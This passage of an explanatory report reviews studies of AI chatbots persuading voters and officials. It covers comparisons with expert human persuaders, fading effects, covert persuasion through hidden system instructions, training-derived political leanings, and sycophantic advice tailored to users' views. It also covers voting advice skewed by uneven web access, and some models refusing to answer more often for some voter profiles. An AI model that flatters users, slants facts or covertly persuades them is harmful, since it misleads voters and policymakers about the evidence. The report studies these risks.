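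In all three countries, chatbots arguing for candidates of the right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for candidates of the left, although both were given the same instruction to be factual. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conclude that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Voters on one side may get less accurate information even if nobody intends it.

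Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and Lin's team judged their US effect to be larger than an advertisement's. Those comparisons rely on separate studies with different people and questions, but Chen and colleagues compared a video with AI conversations directly. In August 2025 they asked participants whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of an advocate arguing that they should, some talked to one of four AI models that argued the same, and others watched an unrelated video. The advocate's video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the conversations raised it by 20.3. Unlike Hackenburg's points, these are percentages of participants, and anyone who moved from neutral to mild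 support counts towards the increase.

The evidence that AI outperformed advertising comes mainly from this one issue. In a parallel test on the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues borrowed an estimate from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. That gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for AI. Their second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models and did not test an advertisement. The treatments also differed in length, and the chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation. The video may have been as persuasive per minute as the chatbot, or more so.

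### AI against expert human persuaders

Campaigns and lobby groups can already hire people to persuade others in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore compared AI with skilled people who had good reason to try hard. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and comprised 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

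Three of the experiments concerned political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy, and software then immediately matched them with a human or AI persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The written conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all using the fact-based prompt from the *Science* experiments.

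The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The top prize was £1,000 for every group except the random members of the public.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
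|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

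AI was more persuasive than people in every comparison and on each of the ten issues. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

During coaching, debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only one point, which could be chance. The table understates how far the gap closed, because its last figure compares the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Measured that way, AI's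 lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

Shortening and slowing the AI's messages did close the gap. Debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version limited to messages of about the debaters' length, sent after a similar delay. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

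The limits also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in effect between human and AI persuaders.

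This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say, and that it had no special psychological insight. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of length, because the restricted AI was both slower and briefer. The match with the coached debaters was also inexact, since the restricted AI averaged 6.4 exchanges to their 4.7, which works out at about 350 words to 280.

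The experiment's interface also limited the human persuaders. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, it disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, several times slower than ordinary speech. A lobbyist in a member's office can speak at a normal pace and leave behind a 20-page briefing. AI's lead over experts in typed chats may not carry over to such meetings, which are common in assemblies.

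It is unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument the person finds convincing, or that people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right affects whether this counts as manipulation. A person who weighs 37 claims and finds a good one has learned something, but if the length of the list is what impresses them, they are relying on a mental shortcut that could persuade them of a bad case just as easily.

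Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but participants could not tell which kind they had met. If false claims changed participants' minds, they did so by deceiving people who were poorly placed to notice.

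Prior knowledge of the issue gave some protection against AI persuasion, at least relative to human persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures don't measure the total effect of talking to the AI, so the lead could have shrunk because the AI persuaded knowledgeable people less or because human persuaders persuaded them more. The more knowledgeable participants knew more than most other people in an online survey, a standard that a member who has spent years on a housing committee would easily meet.

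### Whether the change lasts and leads to action

Most of the effect wears off within months. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after the same period in the US election experiment. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their contest between AI and human persuaders. Among the 2,782 who answered the political questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

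The small effect that remained suggests that some of the change in views was real, because people who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to repeat it so long afterwards. Since most of the effect fades, timing is crucial for a manipulator. A conversation in spring will have little influence on an autumn election unless others follow, but one on the eve of the vote will have almost its full effect. A manipulator who knows when an assembly will vote can time the advice to match, and a law passed while the effect is fresh stays in force after it fades.

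Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI about one of several real petitions, on subjects such as proportional representation and police use of facial recognition. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so these conversations were less open than the others.

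The prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the fact-based prompt was among the best of eight at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the techniques had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the prompts' effects on opinion and on signing. But with only eight prompts, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so they could have missed a moderate one.

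The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. It was therefore mobilising sympathisers as well as making converts, and the formula for votes omits this because it counts only switchers. A supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home adds one vote to a side, while a convert also takes one from the other. Mobilisation matters more in a mass electorate, where many people don't vote, than in an assembly whose members are expected to attend.

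Donating money asks slightly more of people than signing a petition, and AI again did better than professionals at persuading them to do it. In the last experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group and the AI by 21. When participants received a new bonus some months later, neither effect was detectable. None of these experiments observed actual voting.

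### What a paid conversation leaves out

The researchers recruited all these participants and usually paid them, though many talked longer than required. Rand points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and calls this a high bar. People who would refuse to discuss politics with a chatbot may also respond differently from those who sign up. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came closer to ordinary use.

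Participants also heard only one side, whereas in a campaign or a council chamber somebody usually answers back. If both sides use equally persuasive AI, their effects might cancel out, or each might win over whomever it reaches first. An experiment with a single persuader can't show which would happen. The two sides also may not have equal access to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

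Each participant then gave an opinion alone, usually within minutes, so these experiments don't test the effect of correction. Discussion might have exposed some of the 37 claims as false, or spread the most memorable ones further.

None of the experiments recruited people because they held public office. Participants' answers didn't commit them to anything, and they had no party line, expert staff or voting record to consider. They also didn't know the people who tried to persuade them. Members of an assembly get much of their advice from colleagues and aides they have known for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage over human persuaders may not extend to those the audience already trusts. The experiments don't show whether politicians are easier or harder to persuade than the public.

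## How can AI advice steer people without openly arguing for anything?

In the experiments on overt persuasion, researchers told the model which side to argue for. Most people who ask an AI advisor about politics use a model without such instructions, and its answer looks like information. The answer can still favour one side because of the facts the model selects, the leanings it acquired in training, its tendency to agree with the user, or the web pages it can reach. This could change votes whether or not it counts as manipulation, which depends on the definition and on who intended what.

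### Selecting and framing facts

A summary of a strike can begin with the workers' grievances or with the disruption to the city, and both versions can be accurate. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such differences affect readers. In the study, 1,912 people in the United States read summaries of two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The default prompt told the model only to act as a historian and teacher, while two other versions had a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. The researchers kept all three versions factually accurate.

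Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries 3.57. Those who read summaries with a liberal framing averaged 3.67, and those who read conservative ones 3.36. The default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The default effect was 0.14 standard deviations, larger than the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found for stealth persuasion, though Shu's participants answered straight after reading.

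The result is weaker than it seems because the experiment had no group that read nothing. It shows that GPT-4o and Wikipedia differ, but not which is closer to neutral. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no detectable effect on any group. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and other models may frame the same events differently.

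Evidence on whether AI news summaries add political slant is mixed. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (2024) examined 20,344 summaries of articles on issues such as abortion and immigration, and found that several models leaned liberal without being asked to. But according to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), web browsers with built-in AI tend to produce summaries that are more neutral than the original articles. Both findings could be true of the same system, which might tone down a partisan article but add its own slant to a neutral one.

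In a British study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves. The results suggest that switching from search to chatbots may not spread misinformation, but a test of factual knowledge would not detect framing.

### Leanings acquired in training

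Nobody had asked GPT-4o for a liberal account of the Seattle strike, so the slant probably came from its training. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured such leanings by having models answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. In the paper's current version, which covers 43 models, every model they placed on the voters' scale fell on the Democratic side. About half of the models' positions across all issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

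A model's overall political leaning doesn't reliably predict its answer on a given question. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. A council member who has heard that a chatbot "leans left" could easily correct for bias in the wrong direction when asking it about the police budget.

The models' political leanings seem to come mostly from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. Before it, all three were fairly close to the political centre, though one already leaned Democratic in one of the two surveys used. Afterwards, all three answered much like strong Democrats. Developers make the decisions in post-training, but this doesn't mean they wanted this result.

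Aldahoul's team also put political questions from about a thousand real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models, because these questions are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire. Three other AI models classed between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral, but liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for all five, by 7 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast and by 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The exact figures are doubtful because the judging models often disagreed, and one of them, GPT-4o, was itself among the most liberal models in the survey test.

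The paper's findings on whether a leaning affects users changed between versions. The first version reported that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its position. For the later version, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The 1,523 American participants considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Depending on random assignment, they either gave their view at once or first discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes.

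For each topic, the researchers picked models with especially liberal or conservative positions. Some were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally, and these moved opinion by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the system prompt told the same models to argue for their side, the effect was 10.6 points larger. In both cases, participants saw what looked like an informational chat.

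The experiment makes a large effect from an unprompted leaning unlikely. By a rough calculation from its margin of error, people who talked to the most conservative and the most liberal models could differ by at most about four percentage points in an evenly divided group. Smaller effects are still possible, as is an effect that builds up over many conversations. Familiarity may also help explain the contrast with the history summaries, since far more Americans have a view on gun control than on a strike in 1919. It may have contributed to the gap between Trump and the Massachusetts ballot measure too.

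On this evidence, a hidden instruction is the greater danger, and early work supports this. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task resembling an official's. Participants allocated a budget, submitted it to a chatbot for feedback, asked follow-up questions and then made a final allocation. The researchers had used prompts to make some versions of the chatbot, GPT-3.5-turbo, partisan, and these versions influenced people's decisions. Because the bias came from prompts, the experiment shows what a deployer could do with a model and is weaker evidence about the leanings a model has by default.

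*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real bills from the Romanian parliament, compared their reasoning with the official justifications, and concluded that made-up reasoning posed a greater risk than a stable political lean. The risk depended on the task and on how well the training data covered the subject. A member of a small country's parliament may therefore get worse advice about a domestic bill than an American legislator would about a federal one, even if no one has biased the model.

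### Telling users what they want to hear

A model that leans one way on an issue tends to push all its users in that direction, while sycophancy pushes each user towards what they already think. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, chatbots are on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm the view of someone who asks for advice.

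For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation based in Germany and Switzerland, wrote prompts of the kind it expected officials to use. In one, a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament asks a chatbot to answer two emails, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and one from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both emails ask what the evidence "most strongly supports" on AI regulation. The chatbot's reply to Esken's office said that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to Merz's office said that it favoured caution. The chatbot claimed "medium confidence" in each.

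But the emails differed in more than the politician's name and party. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about the burden on companies. The analyst had also asked the chatbot to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". The stated opinions or that instruction, rather than the party, may therefore have caused the reversal. The reversal is troubling either way, because both senders had asked for an evidence-based answer and the evidence was the same.

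A second test changed only the source of an argument. A chatbot rated a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a university. It rated the same words at 0.58 when the prompt attributed them to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot found it implausible that the foundation would make such an argument. People often do the opposite and take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who would normally reject it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), the technical paper behind the tests, also cites earlier research in which an AI model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

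AlgorithmWatch calls its tests small-scale and says that the reversal was "not a universal pattern". Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and sometimes the chatbot pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular assumption. The examples show that such reversals can happen, but not how often. They also expose a problem with common advice on writing prompts. Some guidance for officials recommends adding context, such as which minister a briefing is for, but the model can then slant its answer towards what that minister is likely to want.

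Leaving out the minister's name may not stop a chatbot from tailoring its advice. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had AI-generated personas discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The personas didn't state their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it. Depending on the persona, they expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts and recommended different news sources. They also moved towards the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The effect was strongest for personas with extreme views. Because the "users" were AI models, the study shows how the chatbots behaved but not whether people would have believed them.

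### Why seeing through flattery is not enough

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why users who know about sycophancy can only partly discount it. In the model, an AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects how well a decision will turn out. Its objective rewards accuracy, but also the user's "perceived welfare", meaning how well off the user believes they are. This gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to be true. The tilt changes the political content of the advice and makes it less responsive to the facts.

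A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. A council member votes on 100 rent caps. Half would work and half would fail, and the AI knows which. An AI guided only by accuracy would give the right answer every time. The AI in this example always passes on welcome news but hides unwelcome news 40% of the time.

| What the member hopes | Told "it works" when it does | Told "it works" when it doesn't |
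|---|---|---|
| The cap works | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| The cap fails | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Advice can polarise people who take it at face value. A trusting member who hopes for success hears "it works" in 70 of 100 cases, believes it every time, and is wrong 20 times. A trusting member who hopes for failure is also wrong 20 times, in the other direction. The two therefore hold opposite beliefs about the same cap in 40 of the 100 cases, although both consulted an AI that knew the answer.

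A hopeful member who understands how the AI tends to answer does better, because they work out that "it works" is true in only 50 of 70 cases and lower their confidence to 71%. But they can't tell which 20 answers are false, so they can be certain only in the 30 cases where the answer is "it doesn't work." Honest advice would make them certain in all 100. If they want to be at least 80% sure before voting for a cap, they will reject it every time, including the 50 times it would have worked.

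Getting the same answer whether or not the cap works harms this member because, however sceptical they are, they can't learn from it whether the cap works. A fixed exaggeration would do them no harm. If the AI always overstated the fall in rents by three percentage points, they could subtract three and recover the truth.

Egorov and Sonin also find that greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice but can make the advice itself worse. One possible reason is that an AI has to exaggerate more to please someone who discounts good news. Better-informed users, by contrast, get more informative and less tilted advice. This may be because they would not believe a false answer, which makes it harder to please them with one. A member of the housing committee would then get better advice on the rent cap than colleagues who had never studied the subject and need good advice more.

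The distortion matters most when people's hopes and beliefs diverge. The AI has much more to gain from comforting a member who has promised voters a cap but begun to doubt it than from comforting someone who wants the cap to work, already thinks it will, and so needs little reassurance. In the usual picture of an echo chamber, by contrast, the people most at risk are those whose wishes and beliefs already agree.

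Researchers could also use the model to design a better test than the one with the two emails. They could vary users' stated preferences separately from their stated beliefs, and work out from the replies how much the AI responds to the facts. Esken's and Merz's offices differed in party, preferences and concerns at once, so comparing their emails can't separate these influences.

It is uncertain how well the theory describes real advice. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants advice from an AI in 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more reasons for what users were already inclined to do. Yet on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not expected.

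The two results are compatible. Tilted advice can still contain something the user had not thought of, and even in the rent-cap example the hopeful member hears bad news 30 times. People may be better off with a sycophantic advisor than with none, but worse off than with an honest one. But the experiment covered much more than politics, and people may be less willing to give up a political view than an ordinary plan.

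### Uneven access to the web

When an AI searches the web, its advice depends on what it is allowed to read. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied how this affects voting advice during Japan's February 2026 snap election, in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* In the last week of the campaign, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of eleven parties. They sent 36,300 prompts in Japanese, each describing an invented voter's sex, region, and urban or rural home. Nearly all also named the voter's most important issue and gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it.

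When an invented voter gave no opinion, no model recommended the Japanese Communist Party in more than 7.3% of cases. Opposing changes to the pacifist constitution raised that rate by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Left-leaning views on defence spending and corporate donations had similar effects, while views on consumption tax made little difference. The party has about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house, according to *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (Hall, 2026). It also wasn't the only match, because on every issue where it took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same position.

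Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what the models could read. The Communist Party's website is fully open and includes a daily newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, which looks like any other news site. Many large Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The party's site was among the most frequently cited sources, and the models often classified its newspaper as news media. The newspaper does publish news, so the label isn't simply wrong, but a voter would want to know who owns it.

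The study's follow-up tests weaken this explanation. After the election, the researchers repeated the exercise with web search switched off, and left-leaning opinions still increased recommendations of the Communist Party. The effect shrank substantially in two of the original models but hardly changed in newer ones. With search and without it, the effect was 56 and 60 percentage points for GPT-5.4, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Grok 4.1 Fast cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet was among the models that most strongly favoured the Communists. When Grok could also search posts on X, no party's share changed by more than two points.

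Live access to websites can therefore explain only part of the pattern. The open site may have influenced the models earlier, as training text, or the models may associate pacifism with the party best known for it. The study provides evidence that models from competing companies can converge on the same odd recommendation, but much weaker evidence about the cause. No real voters took part, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

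AI advisors can also decline to answer more often for some voters than for others. GPT-5 Mini refused to name a party for 21% of the right-leaning profiles and 16% of the left-leaning ones. For voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, it refused 38% of the time.

Parties have an incentive to exploit this, and Hall expects them to start writing their websites for AI models to read. A cautious advisor may make that easier. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida, it avoided recommending anyone and compared the candidates' positions. But it repeated what they claimed to care about without checking their voting records, so it was in effect passing on campaign material.

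### What a user could detect

Sycophancy is the easiest of these influences to check for. A user can open a new conversation, ask the same question while claiming the opposite opinion, and see whether the evidence offered now supports that opinion. The test takes a minute and requires no expertise. AlgorithmWatch supports similar proposals that officials try several prompts for each task. But people have little reason to run the test when the first answer is the one they hoped for. A question's wording may also reveal the user's views, as it did in *AI Pandering*, so asking a neutral-sounding question is a weaker check than reversing the stated opinion.

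Readers can see only some of the sources behind an AI's advice. Both versions of Grok included links in every answer about the Japanese election, while GPT-5 Mini did so in 92% of answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.1%. Readers who follow the links may discover that a newspaper belongs to a party, but the answer doesn't list the articles the system could not open. Since GPT-5.4 gave much the same advice with search switched off, checking its links would not have shown why its advice favored one party.

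Readers can detect framing if they have an original to compare it with. An official who asks for a summary of a 60-page consultation can check the document for objections the summary left out, though this uses some of the time the summary was meant to save. A voter who asks for the history of a strike has no single original to check, and would have to read another account to notice that the first was slanted.

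Leanings from training are the hardest to see, because a user can learn almost nothing about a pattern from one answer on one subject. Researchers found them by asking dozens of models the same questions and comparing the answers with those of thousands of voters. A second opinion from another company's model is only a limited check, since the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way. A user can also ask for the best case against the advice, which should bring out some of what it omitted, but the same model selects the objections.

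## Can AI persuasion reach a mass electorate?

A persuasive chatbot can change an election only if enough voters talk to it about politics. In an eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it can try to persuade them only when the conversation provides an opportunity.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The researchers built a service that worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from the AI system they already used. They then had four weeks to get used to the new service, and they were paid for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

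In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into groups. For 1,422 of them, the researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income. For the few who had no view, the chatbot's side was chosen at random. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used the same service without these instructions, and 632 of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

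Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to jobs and money, which people already discuss with chatbots. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page, for all groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. Reaching that share without the additions would have taken about 11 more weeks. Even with them, the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, or about twice per person in eight weeks.

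After eight weeks, stealth persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote), compared with 0.36 (about 21 points) for the single overt conversation. None of the seven earlier weekly surveys showed a stealth effect.

### Why stealth did so little

Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold difference. Even among people the arguments reached, the estimated stealth effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the overt effect.

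One likely reason is that the stealth conversations contained less about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Another likely reason is that some participants had last met the argument weeks before the final survey. The effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 for openings within the previous week. These people chose when to talk about money, so the comparison isn't randomised, but it fits the fading that other experiments have found.

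Repetition didn't make up for either weakness. Velez and colleagues used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many chances each would give the chatbot to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. This is some evidence against the fear that a familiar chatbot gradually wears down its users' resistance, but two mentions in eight weeks would not wear down many people, and no one in the study was exposed daily.

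### When people discuss the slanted topic

In July, before the main study began, the researchers ran a side experiment that removed the problem of exposure by paying all 4,423 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. One had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account.

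The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several more weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it had fallen to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

Opinions changed mostly on two statements, that too much social media harms young people and that scientists agree it is harmful. Support for banning children under 16 from social media did not detectably change. The chatbot seems to have changed what people believed about the evidence more than what they wanted the government to do.

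Participants didn't know about the slant in either experiment, so secrecy alone can't explain the weak result for basic income. The experiments also differed in that people in July were actually discussing the subject. The comparison is loose because the topics differ, but it suggests that a hidden instruction has more influence over users who raise the subject themselves. A voter who asks about a ballot measure is much like the participants in July, except that the voter isn't paid.

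### One issue, paid users, one platform

Stealth persuasion was probably easier in this study than it would be elsewhere. Participants were paid, so they had more conversations than they otherwise would have, and basic income could be raised naturally in more of them than most political subjects could. On the researchers' platform, questions about economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Opinions on immigration and abortion are also harder to change.

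Other features of the study suggest that persuasion could be stronger outside it. The participants knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. They had used the service for only a month before the arguments began, whereas many people have used the same commercial chatbot for years. The researchers also used a deliberately restrained instruction, while a company could retrain its model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

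Velez and colleagues argue that users would notice if a company tried harder to persuade them. Even with the study's mild stealth version, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences, all between 0.12 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale, are a weak deterrent to a company, especially since the stealth group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the service just as much. The overt conversation raised ratings of the chatbot's intent to persuade far more, by 1.55 standard deviations compared with 0.13 for stealth.

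The experiment covered one issue on one platform. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small, and it is therefore unknown how long the changes in views on basic income lasted.

### From conversations to votes

If 5% of voters have one overt conversation each, and each conversation has the 21-point effect found in the experiment, the electorate moves by 0.05 × 21, or 1.05 percentage points. This overturns any lead smaller than twice that, or 2.1 points. A result of 51 to 49 would become 49.95 to 50.05, but a result of 52 to 48 would still have the same winner.

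That estimate assumes favorable conditions for the campaign. The 21 points came from arguing against people's existing views, and a campaign would have to talk only to its opponents to match this. If half of the people it reached already agreed with it, the shift would be closer to half a point. Separately, if about 40% of the effect remained after a month, as in the *Science* experiments, conversations held a month before the vote would produce a shift of 0.4 points instead of 1.05.

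The other side can also use AI. The table assumes that both campaigns talk only to their opponents, and that each conversation takes place just before the vote and is worth 21 points.

| Voters reached by campaign A | Voters reached by campaign B | Net shift towards A (points) | A overturns a lead smaller than (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0% | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 3% | 0.42 | 0.84 |
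| 5% | 5% | 0 | None |
| 20% | 5% | 3.15 | 6.3 |

Equal campaigns cancel out in the vote total, even though each changes many individual votes. If both use fabricated statistics, the result may be the same as if neither had, but a tenth of the electorate will have heard false figures. Cancellation requires equal skill as well as equal reach. If A's conversations were worth 21 points and B's only 14, A would still gain 0.35 points when both reached the same number of people. Cancellation also requires an opponent with the money and interest to respond, and a landlords' association campaigning on an obscure local measure may not face one.

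In the experiment, the 1-point effect of stealth persuasion is an average that includes people who never encountered the argument. A company that controlled every voter's chatbot would therefore gain about 1 point, or less if it argued in only one direction and many users already agreed. But no company reaches every voter. Epoch AI estimates from a survey that 4.3% of US adults used Claude in a given week in April 2026. A stealth instruction that reached only those people would move the whole electorate by about 0.04 points. The same instruction in ChatGPT, which has many more users, would have a larger effect but would still decide only very close contests.

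### How often voters bring politics to a chatbot

The 5% in the example is invented, and the real figure is hard to determine. About half of US adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users use them to search for information, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is about a fifth of all adults, but most of their searches are unrelated to elections.

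The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week in late September. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for.

A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of users. Suppose that each user has 100 conversations in the ten weeks before an election. At the September rates, the average user would have about 0.5 conversations about elections and make 0.01 requests for a recommendation. At most one user in a hundred could then have asked for a recommendation, and fewer if some asked several times. Up to half could have discussed the election in some way, so a slanted answer would have many more chances to reach someone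 than the number of outright requests suggests.

Political use also rises sharply as a vote approaches. Anthropic found that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. This makes low average use less reassuring, because persuasion just before the vote has the least time to fade.

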